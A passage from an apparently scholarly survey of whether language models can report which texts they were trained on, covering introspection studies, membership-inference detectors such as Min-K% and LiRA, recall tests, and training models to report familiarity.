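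No published study seems to have done this, but in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave six open models a version of the human task. In each trial, the model either copied the second word of a pair or made one up. It then judged the word "external" or "internal" and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

In the first experiment, the judgment came straight after the word. All six models correctly identified every word they had made up. Their accuracy on supplied words ranged from about chance, for one 12-billion-parameter model in one condition, to 100 percent for some others. In many of the errors, the model miscopied the supplied word and then called the word it had written internal.

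In the second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before any source questions. Without feedback, they correctly identified the source of 76 percent of the supplied words but only 38 percent of their own. This difference mostly reflects a tendency to answer "external", since d′ was close to zero for most of the models. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which had a d′ of about 2.0 after ten pairs. Telling Llama after each answer whether it was right raised its d′ to about 2.3, but it then tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

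### Why AUC can reflect bias

Ranjan and colleagues warn that the differences in AUC between models in their first experiment reflect response bias, not ability to tell the sources apart. This is surprising, because AUC normally covers every cutoff and so doesn't depend on where a respondent draws the line. But it can do so only if the ratings are spread out. If a model effectively gives only two answers, the ROC curve has a single point between its corners, and the area is

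AUC = (1 + hit rate − false-alarm rate)/2

In the first experiment, every model has a hit rate of 1, so the AUC can differ only through the false-alarm rate. Ranjan and colleagues attribute those differences entirely to the criterion, but with hit rates at their ceiling, the data can't show whether a model with fewer false alarms is more cautious or better at the task. This problem doesn't apply to the second experiment, where hit rates were lower.

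Familiarity ratings can have the same problem. A model with a d′ of 1.5 that answers only 5 or 95 percent would have an AUC of 0.77 with a neutral criterion. If it leaned strongly towards 95, its AUC would be 0.64 with the same evidence. With finely graded ratings, the AUC would be about 0.86 in both cases. A tester who compares models by AUC should therefore check how many different ratings each one uses.

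Like the list experiments of Cao and colleagues, these experiments test memory for a conversation, because the word pairs were still in the model's input when it judged them. The transcript also showed which words came from the user, and a model has no such transcript of its training. The poor source judgments are discouraging, but none of the source judgments, good or poor, test memory of training data.

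### Matched texts and twin models

The simplest way to control for inference is to compare seen and unseen texts that an outsider would think equally likely to be in the training data. The tester pairs texts of the same kind, from the same month, and of similar fame, measured by something like the number of library editions or web pages, then checks how often the model rates the seen text higher. In the invented test set at the start of this section, this comparison would have shown that the model had no memory of the texts. Matching controls only for the cues the tester has thought of, but random assignment, as in the fine-tuning design, controls for the others too.

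Comparing the model with a twin controls more directly for cues such as a text's style or fame. The twin's training leaves out only the texts in question, so it can draw the same inferences from those cues. If the trained model gives a text a familiarity score of 70 and the twin gives it 68, nearly all of the 70 has nothing to do with exposure.

With two sets of randomly chosen texts, each model can serve as the other's control. Model A trains on set 1 and model B on set 2, and both rate everything. If A₁ is A's average rating of set 1, and so on, the effect of exposure is

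½ × [(A₁ − B₁) + (B₂ − A₂)]

For example, suppose model A was trained on set 1 and model B on set 2. A's ratings average 58 on set 1 and 51 on set 2, while B's average 44 and 49. Subtracting the unexposed model's average from the exposed model's gives 14 for set 1 and −2 for set 2, so exposure raises ratings by 6 points on average. Comparing the models on set 1 alone would have given 14, because A gives higher ratings to everything.

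Such a difference shows that exposure affected the reports, but not how. The trained model might rate the texts it was trained on higher only because their words have become more predictable to it, which is the fluency effect. That hardly matters to someone who wants to know what was in the training data. Predictability misleads when something other than exposure causes it, and the twin's ratings show how much of the trained model's rating has another cause.

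### Asking a different model

Outsiders can't build a twin of a commercial model A, but they can ask another model, B, the same question about A's training data. If B's answers predict what was in that data as well as A's do, A's reports show no knowledge that B lacks. The two models should be about equally capable, because a stronger B might simply be better at guessing. The texts should also include many that only one of the models trained on. If both trained on the same books, B's memory would help it guess A's training data, which could make any advantage A has hard to see.

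Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, used this kind of control to study a different sort of self-knowledge in 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. For pairs of sentences that differed in grammaticality, they measured how much more probability each model assigned to one sentence than the other. They also asked the model which sentence was better, or whether each was acceptable, and measured how strongly it preferred one answer. If a model can access its own probabilities, its answers should match them more closely than they match another model's.

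A model's answers could match its own probabilities more closely than another model's simply because a model resembles itself more than it resembles other models. Song and colleagues therefore included models that differed only in the random seed used in training, and controlled for how similar the probabilities were between each pair of models. On the 294 sentence pairs that produced enough disagreement to be informative, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. Models' answers predicted their own probabilities no better than those of near-identical models.

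A second experiment asked models which of two words better continued a text. It used 1,000 items each from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random word sequences, and again found no advantage for a model's own probabilities. The results were the same among the largest models alone. The models answered most of the grammar questions correctly, so they weren't merely failing to understand the questions.

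These results bear on familiarity reports because the trace a text leaves in a model consists largely of changed probabilities. If a model can't report its probabilities for a sentence in front of it, it may not be able to report that training raised them. But most models learn grammar in much the same way, so the models tested had little private knowledge of it to report. They may have more private knowledge of their training data, which can differ a great deal between models. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that larger, closed models might succeed, and they gave their models no training for the task.

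### More copies, higher ratings

In the fine-tuning design, each passage is randomly assigned to appear 1, 4, 16 or 64 times in the training data. Nothing in the passage reveals the number, so a model that relies on cues in the text should give every group the same average rating. If the model can report its memory traces, the average should rise with the number of copies.

Averages of 40, 41, 46, 58 and 75 for passages with 0, 1, 4, 16 and 64 copies would suggest that the reports depend on memory but that a single exposure hardly changes them. An average of 40 in every group would mean that repetition made no difference, even if the same model did well on famous books. To see whether a rise could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the copy counts among the passages a few thousand times and check how often the shuffled data rise as steeply. The twin should show no rise.

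The tester has to assign the number of copies of each text at random. In an ordinary corpus, the texts with the most copies are also the most famous, as Nik Khah's famous lines showed, so a model could produce a rising curve from fame alone. A curve that levels off at the top isn't necessarily evidence against memory, because many ratings may already be close to 100.

### A reality check on introspection

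Researchers disagree about whether language models can observe their own internal states. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) propose two criteria for introspection, privileged access and second-order computation. Privileged access means that the report depends on internal states in a way that nobody could work out from the input alone. Second-order computation means that the model represents something about its own processing, such as "I produced this answer by guessing". They argue that recent claims of introspection don't meet both criteria.

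In one experiment that Singh and colleagues re-examined, researchers had measured a model's internal activity as it processed sentences and used the result to sort the sentences into two groups. After seeing examples with their group labels, the model labelled new sentences better than chance, apparently by using information about its own activity. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's representations of the input words before it had processed them in context, and these classifiers did as well as the model or better. When they scrambled the labels used to define what was measured, so that the measurement no longer followed the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common group.

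In another experiment, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic added a pattern representing a concept to the internal activity of Claude models. The models sometimes reported the change and rarely reported one when nothing had been added. Singh and colleagues repeated this with open models and included trials in which only the prompt changed, with a long list of sentences insisting that everything was about, say, poetry. Lindsey's result held for two models, but they often reported an injected thought in the prompt trials too. They still couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart when "prompt manipulation" was one of the possible answers. They may have been detecting only that something was unusual.

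Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, not that models lack the ability. They could not test the version of Claude that Lindsey used, and they offer no direct test of their second criterion.

Privileged access is the criterion that matters for familiarity reports. It can be tested by randomly assigning passages to be included in or excluded from training, because nothing in a passage then reveals whether the model trained on it. Requiring second-order computation is stricter than most users need. A system that printed "I have seen this" whenever a text's probability passed some threshold would not meet that requirement, but it could still be a useful detector of training data.

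### The case for privileged access

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, report that frontier models do have some privileged access. They asked models to predict, without writing out any reasoning, the fifth word of their own reply, for example, or the choice they would make in a moral dilemma after thinking it through. On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021), without special training for the task. But the main comparison is with models that differ in developer, size and training data. Those models might do worse only because they are unlike the model they are predicting. Song and colleagues used near-identical models to test this explanation.

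An earlier study by Felix Binder and others trained models to predict their own behaviour and found that they did this better than other models trained on the same facts to predict that behaviour. Singh and colleagues note that a model could do this by internally working out what it would answer. This is real privileged access, but it helps only a little with exposure, which is a fact about the model's past rather than its next answer.

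Singh and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Dillon Plunkett and others as the most carefully controlled positive result. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices for 100 imaginary people, such as which condo to buy. They randomly set how much each person cared about five features, but included only the resulting choices in the training data. When asked how heavily they weighed each feature, the models gave answers that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights behind their choices. The same models without this training gave answers that correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01 with the weights behind the trained models' choices.

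Something the models had learned only from examples affected their reports about themselves, which is the best reason to think that familiarity reports could work. However, the models had learned a habit from thousands of consistent examples, whereas most texts appear in training only a few times. Describing a habit is also different from identifying the examples that produced it.

Song, Mahowald, Hu and Harvey Lederman set a stricter standard in another 2025 paper, which Singh and colleagues summarise. A self-report counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method available to a third party that takes no more computation. For an open model, one such method is to read the probabilities it assigns to the text. If those identify training data better than the model's answers do, a tester has little reason to rely on the answers alone.

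## Checking a report against recall, token probabilities and internal activity

A model that claims to have seen a text may remember it or may only be guessing. A tester can also check for memory by asking the model to supply words it could hardly guess, reading the probabilities it assigns to the text, or, if the model is open, examining its internal activity. These tests are sometimes wrong too, but not always on the same texts as the model's reports, so it is useful to compare their results with the reports.

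| | Test finds a trace | Test finds no trace |
|---|---|---|
| **Model claims familiarity** | Memory is a likely explanation, unless the text is famous or easy to predict | The claim may be a guess or a habit, or the trace may be too weak for the test |
| **Model denies familiarity** | The model may be unable to report the trace, or the test may have given a false alarm | The text may be new to the model, or exposure may have left no measurable trace |

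As with the mirror effect, the absence of a trace is informative only if the text would have left a strong one. Suppose a recall test succeeds for 10 percent of texts the model has seen and 1 percent of texts it hasn't. If a text had a 30 percent chance of being in the training data, a failed test lowers that chance only to 28 percent. But if a model claims to have seen a very widely copied poem and can't continue it, the claim probably doesn't come from memory of the words.

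### Continuing a passage

The simplest recall test gives the model the start of a passage and compares its continuation with the real one. A single attempt can miss a text that the model partly remembers. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, gave models the first half of each text and collected 50 or 100 continuations. They scored each continuation by how much of the real second half it reproduced in matching runs of words. They see a case for keeping only the highest score, because a model will rarely reproduce an unseen text by accident. Results improved with more attempts and were best at a temperature near 1.

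On BookMIA, the AUC for three GPT-3.5 models ranged from 0.83 to 0.93, depending on the model and the measure of overlap. Those scores are probably too high, since BookMIA compares famous older books with books from 2023.

A model may also fail to continue a text because its developer has stopped it from reciting. When the New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023, its evidence included 100 articles that GPT-4 had reproduced almost exactly. Ravichander and colleagues prompted models with the openings of those articles and found that, as of May 2024, the models no longer reproduced them exactly, probably because of further training or a filter on the output. When they mixed the articles with 100 CNN articles published after the models' training cutoff, only 47 percent of the texts that the continuation test flagged for GPT-4 came from the Times, slightly below the 50 percent expected from flagging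 texts at random.

### Missing names and surprising words

Asking a model to restore one missing word can show whether it remembers a text. In a name-cloze test, which Kent Chang and others used on books in 2023, the tester removes a character's name from a passage and asks the model to fill it in. This works only for passages that contain a name, so Ravichander and colleagues extended the idea to any word that is hard to guess from its context. For example, "hexagon" is hard to guess in one of their excerpts, which calls a person far outside the narrator's inner circle "basically a hexagon".

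They chose the words with BERT, a small older model that is less likely to have memorised the texts. One version of the test picks words to which BERT gives a low probability. Another picks words that BERT ranks below many alternatives, which excludes words that are improbable only because BERT gives nearly all the probability to one obvious alternative.

Ravichander and colleagues tried these tests on about 8,000 excerpts from BookMIA. They counted an excerpt as seen if the model restored at least two of the missing words. The false-alarm rates in the table are calculated from their published precision and hit rates.

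| Model | Continuation: hits | Continuation: false alarms | Names: hits | Names: false alarms | Improbable words: hits | Improbable words: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 48% | 75% | 16% | 62% | 14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 70% | 61% | 47% | 10% | 12% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 35% | 30% | 30% | 9% | 9% | 5% |

GPT-4 restored the names about 4.6 times as often for seen excerpts as for unseen ones, but produced a close continuation only 1.3 times as often. However, a model that knows a famous novel only from web pages may still know its characters, so fame could explain part of the advantage of testing with names. Obscure details, such as a character being a hexagon, are much harder to learn from a plot summary.

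A model can also restore a missing word by reasoning. When Ravichander and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a school science exam, it supplied "photosynthesis" in a question about what the process produces, as many students could. They therefore discard any word that a small chat model can restore. They tested this method by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on GPQA, a set of expert science questions published after the model's cutoff. Before fine-tuning, the model restored 17 percent of the improbable words, or 7 percent after they discarded the guessable ones. After fine-tuning, it restored 90 and 85 percent. Because the researchers deliberately exposed the model to these questions, the increase is good evidence that the test detects memory, though fine-tuning leaves a stronger trace than most pretraining does.

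The three tests identified partly different excerpts, so Ravichander and colleagues recommend using several. Counting a text as seen whenever any test is positive would raise the false-alarm rate, just as using a book's highest rating does.

### Lower loss as recognition

Training on a text may change the probabilities a model assigns to it even if the model can't recall it. In 2023, Orhan compared models' losses on sentences they had studied and sentences they had not, copying the design of psychologist Roger Shepard's 1967 test of people's memory for sentences. The unstudied sentences included 600 unrelated ones and, in another experiment, paraphrases of the studied ones. Orhan ran each experiment four times with new samples, on models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters.

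After one exposure, the models were less accurate at rejecting paraphrases than unrelated sentences, but after two, accuracy was nearly perfect for both. Even after one exposure, every model exceeded Orhan's estimate of human accuracy from Shepard's experiment. In another test, the models studied strings of 25 random words from *Moby-Dick*. Models normally assign a much lower loss to ordinary sentences than to random words, but after a single exposure, the studied strings had the lower loss.

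When Orhan continued training one model on news text for up to 100,000 updates, its recognition of the studied sentences declined much less than its recall. A model that can't continue a text may therefore still retain some memory of it, at least under Orhan's favourable conditions.

### Min-K%

Orhan could compare a studied sentence with a foil of the same kind. Someone with a single suspect text has no such comparison, and the text may have a low loss just because it is easy to predict. Min-K%, which Weijia Shi and others proposed in 2023, therefore ignores the easy tokens. It averages the log-probabilities of only the *k* percent of tokens that the model found least likely:

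Min-K%(*x*) = (1/|*E*|) × Σ ln *p*(*x*ᵢ | earlier tokens), summed over the tokens *i* in *E*

Here *E* is the set of least likely tokens and |*E*| is their number. The idea is that an unseen text usually contains a few words that surprise the model, while training on a text makes its oddest words less surprising. Suppose a model assigns these probabilities to a sentence of five tokens:

| Token | Probability | Log-probability |
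|---|---|---|
| The | 0.2 | −1.61 |
| baker | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| owned | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| a | 0.6 | −0.51 |
| heron | 0.001 | −6.91 |

With *k* at 40, *E* contains "baker" and "heron", and the score is (−4.61 − 6.91)/2 = −5.76. The average over all five tokens is −3.33. If training doubled the probabilities of "baker" and "heron" and left the other three unchanged, the Min-K% score would rise by 0.69 and the plain average by 0.28. A score closer to zero counts as evidence of exposure, but the tester needs labelled texts to set the threshold.

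A more recent detector also accounts for how uncertain the model's predictions were. In *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026) subtract half the entropy from the loss. Entropy measures how uncertain the model's prediction of the next token is, and equals the average loss to expect if the model's probabilities are right. If two texts both have a loss of 2.0 but entropies of 1.0 and 3.0, their scores are 1.5 and 0.5. The text with the lower score is more likely to have been in the training data, because the model predicted it well despite being uncertain. The method counts each token only the first time it appears in the text, since repeated words are easier to predict.

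Across five models, this raised the average AUC on WikiMIA from 0.676 for Min-K% to 0.696, and on a similar set of Stack Exchange posts from 0.593 to 0.628. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, it found 22 percent of the seen Wikipedia texts, compared with 17 percent for Min-K%. Both sets separate seen from unseen texts by date, so some of this modest success may come from differences between older and newer texts rather than from memory.

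### Current detectors on fairer tests

Hallinan and colleagues tried to remove differences in subject by comparing two versions of the same Wikipedia summaries, one from the end of 2016 and one from 2024 or later. The table shows the AUCs for this comparison alongside those for a set in which the seen texts come from articles written before 2017 and the unseen texts come from different articles written after March 2024.

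| Method | Model | Different articles | Versions of the same articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated continuation | GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Repeated continuation | GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Repeated continuation | LLaMA 65B | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Min-K% | LLaMA 65B | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Min-K% | LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.52 |

GPT-4 can continue an article about a 2015 election partly because it learned the result in training, which it couldn't have done for an election after its cutoff. When the comparison is between two versions of the same article, knowing the result helps much less, and most of the apparent success disappears. Hallinan and colleagues suggest that newer models such as GPT-4o have better privacy protections, but GPT-4o scored 0.83 on different articles, well above the 0.65 to 0.68 of the GPT-3.5 models.

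The scores on matched versions may also understate what the detectors can do. The newer version can share long passages with the older one, and a model released in 2023 may have trained on a version from between the two. Experiments in which researchers control the training data give better evidence.

One such method, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), uses many reference models, some trained with the text and some without, and checks which group's losses the tested model's loss more closely resembles. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) applied it to language models trained for one pass over their data. Even with many reference models, the AUC stayed below 0.7 at every model size. Training for several passes made detection easier.

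Ke and colleagues found that the difference in loss between trained and untrained texts grew with repetition. They took 111 Wikipedia excerpts newer than GPT-Neo 1.3B, an open model from 2021, and trained the model on a random 56 of them. The average loss per token differed between the two groups by 0.04 before training, 0.94 after eight passes and 2.63 after 16. For comparison, the single insertions of Banaei and colleagues changed token log-probabilities by an average of 0.022. After four passes in Ke and colleagues' experiment, subtracting entropy raised the hit rate at 5 percent false alarms by about 18 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 32.

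A detector too weak to settle individual cases can still be useful for ranking texts. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's positive results became much less reliable when the models were trained to avoid overfitting and seen items made up a smaller, more realistic share of the total. The scores still put items in a meaningful order, but the items at the very top, which an accuser would pick, were unstable.

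### Signals for known entities

A model's internal activity can also signal whether it can recall facts about something. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) looked for such signals with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into patterns that researchers can study separately. Some patterns appeared when a model processed the name of an athlete or film it could recall facts about, and others appeared when it processed an unfamiliar name.

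Researchers could change these patterns to make the model refuse questions about entities it knew, or make up details about unknown ones when it would otherwise have refused. The patterns also seem to interfere with the parts of the model that normally move facts about an entity to the position where the answer begins. The researchers found the patterns in a model without chat training, but the same patterns affected refusals in the chat version, so chat training had apparently reused an existing signal.

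This is encouraging for familiarity reports because it shows that an internal signal of knowledge can influence whether a model claims to know something. But the signal concerns facts about an entity, so the paywalled article described at the start would probably count as known too. The experiments don't show that a model has a similar signal for a particular passage, especially one that names nobody famous.

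### Detectors that read internal activity

Tang and colleagues look for traces of texts more directly. Their detector runs 100 seen and 100 unseen texts through the model and records which neurons, the individual units in the model's layers, activate. It labels a neuron "member" if it is active more than 1.5 times as often for seen texts as for unseen ones, and "non-member" if the reverse is true. To score a new text, it divides the share of member neurons that are active by the share of non-member neurons that are active. It uses the layers where the numbers of member and non-member neurons are most unequal.

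The detector's AUC of 0.997 on news articles, described earlier, may mean only that it learned to spot machine-altered prose. With two models, it scored 0.76 and 0.72 on Wikipedia texts separated by date, but 0.57 and 0.59 on abstracts of research papers. Tang and colleagues suggest that technical abstracts are harder to memorise. The seen and unseen abstracts may also have been more alike, which would have left the detector fewer differences to learn.

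A tester can check whether the detector relies on differences between seen and unseen texts, such as date or style, by repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of neurons, on a twin model that never trained on the seen texts. If the detector does as well there, it is picking up those differences, and its success is not evidence of memory.

### Combining a prior, a report and a recall result

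Suppose a tenth of the books in a collection were in a model's training data, and the model gives one of them a 6. In the 400-text example, a 6 has a likelihood ratio of 5, which raises the probability from 10 to 36 percent. The tester then asks the model to continue a passage. If this succeeds for 20 percent of seen books and 2 percent of unseen ones, a success has a likelihood ratio of 10. Multiplying gives

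odds = 1/9 × 5 × 10 = 50/9

or a probability of 85 percent. A failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82, so it would lower the probability only from 36 to 31 percent.

This calculation assumes that, among both seen and unseen books, the model is no more likely to give a high rating to books it can continue. That is unlikely, because a model may give a high rating because it can continue the passage. If it gave a 6 to every book it could continue, a 6 and a successful continuation would occur together for 20 percent of seen books and 2 percent of unseen ones. The combined likelihood ratio would then be 10, not 50, and the probability that the book was seen would be 53 percent.

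Under the same assumption, a failed continuation after a 6 lowers the probability that the book was seen more than the simple calculation suggests. The model gives a 6 to 250 of the 1,000 seen books and 50 of the 1,000 unseen ones. Of these, 50 seen and 30 unseen books fail the recall test. The combined ratio is therefore about 1.7 and the probability is 16 percent, about half the figure from multiplication.

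Fame can cause the same problem even if the model doesn't use recall to choose its rating. Because the web quotes famous books so often, the model is more likely to rate one highly and to continue its text correctly, even if the book itself wasn't in the training data. If the tester has also set a high prior because the book is famous, as Source Library did for widely published works, the tester is counting fame three times.

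To correct for this, the tester can use labelled texts to estimate the likelihood ratio for each combination of results, much as with pooled passages, or fit a logistic curve that takes both scores as inputs. Either way, the tester needs many unseen texts. If the two results were independent, only one unseen book in 1,000 would have both a 6 and a successful continuation, so a ratio estimated from a small test set would depend almost entirely on luck. In that case, it is safer to use only the stronger result and treat the other as a check.

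### Finding where a report fails

When a model has a measurable trace of a text but reports on it poorly, the tester can try to find out where the information is lost. The fine-tuning design with randomly assigned passages is well suited to this. The tester collects the model's answers and measures how much lower the model's loss is than the twin's on each passage. The tester also trains simple classifiers to predict exposure from the model's internal activity, at the end of the passage and just before the answer, and scores them on passages they did not train on. The invented AUCs below show two possible results.

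| Measure | Failure of access | Failure of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Loss compared with the twin | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Internal activity at the end of the passage | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Internal activity just before the answer | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Model's stated number from 0 to 100 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

In both columns, training left a clear trace. In the access column, the classifier can detect exposure while the model processes the passage but not when it is about to answer. In the reporting column, the information is still there just before the answer but doesn't affect the number the model reports. If even the comparison with the twin were at 0.50, there would be no sign of a trace, and the tester couldn't attribute the failure to either access or reporting.

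When a model answers "no" by default, that is also a failure of reporting, but the tester can sometimes get around it by reading the probability the model assigns to "yes" instead of its answer.

These comparisons can mislead, because a classifier may pick up information that the model never uses, or miss information stored in a form the classifier can't detect. The experiments on known entities suggest a more direct test, which is to strengthen the pattern the classifier uses and check whether the familiarity rating rises, then repeat this with random patterns of equal size. If only the classifier's pattern raises the rating, the signal can influence the report but may normally be too weak to do so.

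## Training a model to report familiarity more accurately

If training has left a measurable trace of a text in a model, but the model's answers about that text are no better than chance, further training might teach it to use the trace in its answers. A developer could show the model passages already known to be in or out of its training data, ask how likely it is that each was included, and reward accurate answers. No published study seems to have done this, but several have trained models to report other facts about themselves, such as whether they can answer a question or what habits they have learned.

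### Training on labelled exposure

The 600 matched pairs from the fine-tuning design would supply the labels. After training the model on one passage from each pair, the developer sets aside 200 pairs for testing. For each passage in the other 400 pairs, the developer asks the model, as a yes-or-no question, whether the passage was in its training data, and records J, the probability of "yes" relative to "no". The software then adjusts the weights to lower the log score of J.

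Because the log score is proper, the model gets its best expected score when J equals the probability of exposure given the evidence it can use. A model with no usable evidence would learn to answer 50 percent every time, since half of the passages in this training set are seen. The answers therefore need a base-rate correction before anyone applies them to a collection with a different share of seen passages.

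The training loss should be computed only on the answer. If it also included the passage, the model would learn to predict the "unseen" passages too, making their labels false. Even then, all 800 passages are used in training, so only the 200 held-out pairs can test the result.

This training can't supply evidence that the model's weights lack. Even with a comparison model, Banaei and colleagues could seldom identify a document added once to the training data, and a model trained to report familiarity would probably do no better without one. It makes sense to start with passages that appeared 16 or 64 times, then test how far the ability extends to rarer ones.

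Two related projects use parts of this design. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) studies signs of exposure in models fine-tuned on randomly chosen mathematics problems, and controls the degree of exposure by varying the number of passes over the data. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) trains a model to reconstruct candidate texts and uses the results to infer which were in its training data, which is closer to a trained recall test than to a familiarity report.

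### Shortcuts and how to catch them

If the labels came from an ordinary corpus, the model could score well most easily by judging texts by their age or fame. Nik Khah measured a trace of exposure so faint that it would be much harder to learn from than fame. The model's reports would therefore improve, even on new texts of the same kind, without the model gaining better access to its memory.

Random assignment removes those cues but leaves other shortcuts. The model could memorise the right answer for each of the 800 passages. It could also learn to answer "yes" for any predictable text, which works for these passages but fails on a standard legal disclaimer it has never seen. Or it could learn to recognise the effects of one recent round of fine-tuning, which may differ from those of pretraining.

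| Held-out test | If the model learned a shortcut | If it has access to memory |
|---|---|---|
| New passages from the same random draw | Chance, if it memorised the answers | Above chance |
| New topics and kinds of text | Chance, if it relied on features of the training topics | Above chance |
| Unseen but predictable texts | High ratings, if it relied on predictability | Low ratings |
| Passages randomly inserted during pretraining | Chance, if it detects only recent fine-tuning | Above chance for passages with a strong trace |
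| The same passages, in a model trained on the other half of each pair | The same ratings as before | Ratings that reverse |

Swapping the model is especially informative because the passages stay the same and only the exposure changes. The developer can do this by putting the report training into an adapter, a small set of added weights that works with different copies of the same model. The developer could also train the adapter on many copies, each exposed to a different random selection of passages. The right answer for a passage would then be "yes" for some copies and "no" for others, so memorising the passage wouldn't help.

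For the pretraining test, the models of Wei and colleagues are a good choice, since they include randomly inserted passages.

### Judging what it can answer

Fu and colleagues ran the most detailed test of whether a model's self-reports can keep up with changes in its weights. They asked the models, "Can you answer this question correctly?", so the reports are about whether the models could answer a question, not whether they had seen a text in training.

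The table shows how training on new facts affected accuracy and the AUC of these judgments, and how the AUC changed when the researchers then trained the judgment too.

| Model | Accuracy gain from new facts, in points | AUC at the start | AUC after new facts | AUC after judgment training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2 | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.777 |
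| Qwen2.5-3B | 12 | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 0.724 | 0.682 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6 | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4 | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.839 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 2 | 0.672 | 0.634 | 0.735 |

The largest fall in AUC after training on new facts was 0.220, for Qwen2.5-3B. Judgment training brought all seven models above their starting AUC and preserved nearly all the gains in accuracy. In a separate experiment, however, two older LLaMA-2 models learned many of the answers, but their AUC stayed at 0.500 after judgment training.

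The decline may occur because recalling a fact and judging whether one can recall it depend on different parts of the network. Fu and colleagues disrupted the subject of a question, then restored the model's internal activity one layer at a time to see when the judgment recovered. In the Qwen models, recovery was strongest about two-thirds of the way through the layers, whereas earlier work had located factual recall about a third of the way through. They caution that this doesn't prove there is a separate mechanism.

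Their own method has three stages. In the first, the model learns facts from corrected versions of its own answers. If it attributes *Pride and Prejudice* to Charlotte Brontë, the software replaces only the name and trains the model only on the correction. This disturbs the model less than training it on standard answers. The software also saves copies of the weights as the model learns.

The second stage trains an adapter to predict which questions each saved copy can answer, using the log score of J. An early copy may fail a question that a later one gets right, so the adapter can't succeed by memorising one verdict per question. In the third stage, the model writes brief reasoning, says whether it can answer, then either answers or explains why it can't. It earns rewards for both the judgment and the response.

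On 1,000 held-out trivia questions, Qwen2.5-7B started with an AUC of 0.688. Standard training on new facts lowered this to 0.519, while the first stage of the new method lowered it only to 0.603. The second stage raised it to 0.770 and the third to 0.809. An existing method had already reached 0.810 on the original model, though with lower accuracy on the questions themselves. The new method's main advantage is therefore that it keeps judgments accurate after the model changes.

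Maintaining that advantage requires retraining the adapter as the model learns new facts. When the researchers taught the model two more batches of facts without retraining the adapter, the AUC fell from 0.798 to 0.754. Retraining after each batch kept the AUC near 0.80. The full method also transferred to three other question sets without further training, with AUCs of 0.810, 0.733 and 0.644, compared with 0.768, 0.665 and 0.597 for the original model.

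Misleading cues still affected the model's judgments after training. On 1,149 questions that the model got wrong in all 16 attempts, its average J was 0.41 when its wrong answers varied most and 0.81 when it nearly always gave the same wrong answer. In another test, placing related but incorrect sentences before a question raised the average J from 0.60 to 0.77, while accuracy fell slightly. This resembles the fluency illusion in people, and a trained familiarity report could likewise be too high when a passage only brings related material to mind.

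### Rewarding accurate claims of knowledge

Park and colleagues used a different method to train models to judge whether they knew an answer. Standard training methods can't easily reward agreement between an answer in one conversation and a claim to know it in another, so the researchers made many slightly different copies of the model by adding random noise to its weights, scored each copy, and moved the model towards the ones that did best.

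A copy earned one point for a correct answer and another for an accurate claim about whether it knew the answer. Rewarding only the claims would let a model get a perfect score by answering everything wrong and saying it didn't know the answers. Familiarity training doesn't have this loophole, because the model can't change what was in its training data.

Training raised the second-level d′ described earlier in all five open models, from a range of 0.04–0.64 to 0.89–1.02. Qwen2.5 3B scored highest, slightly above all three commercial models. The models also did better in a format they hadn't trained on, where they could reply "I don't know" instead of answering. Qwen2.5 3B's choice to answer or decline matched its knowledge 78 percent of the time, up from 60 percent.

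The experiment closest to a familiarity test used questions about invented events. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on half of the questions and their answers, which raised its accuracy from about 1 percent to 52 percent. They then trained its self-reports using only ordinary trivia. Its d′ on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65, although it had never been trained to judge its knowledge of them. This is good evidence that training a model to report on one body of knowledge can improve its reports on another that it learned separately.

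The result is still about knowing answers. But someone could repeat the experiment, ask the model which fictional questions it had trained on, and score its replies against the list of training questions.

### Describing what training did

Other researchers have trained models to describe their own habits or internal workings. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) first taught two GPT-4o models the random preferences of 100 imaginary people. They then trained the models to state the correct weights for 50 of these people and tested them on the other 50. The correlation between the stated weights and those behind the models' choices rose from 0.54 to 0.74 for GPT-4o and from 0.50 to 0.75 for the smaller model.

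To test whether this generalised further, the researchers asked about 100 new characters whose preferences the models had never been taught. The correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. This is encouraging but harder to interpret, because a model's untrained preferences probably follow common sense, so it may have become better at guessing them. Plunkett and colleagues note that learning a preference might also have taught the models to describe it without inspecting their own workings, and they don't claim to have shown introspection.

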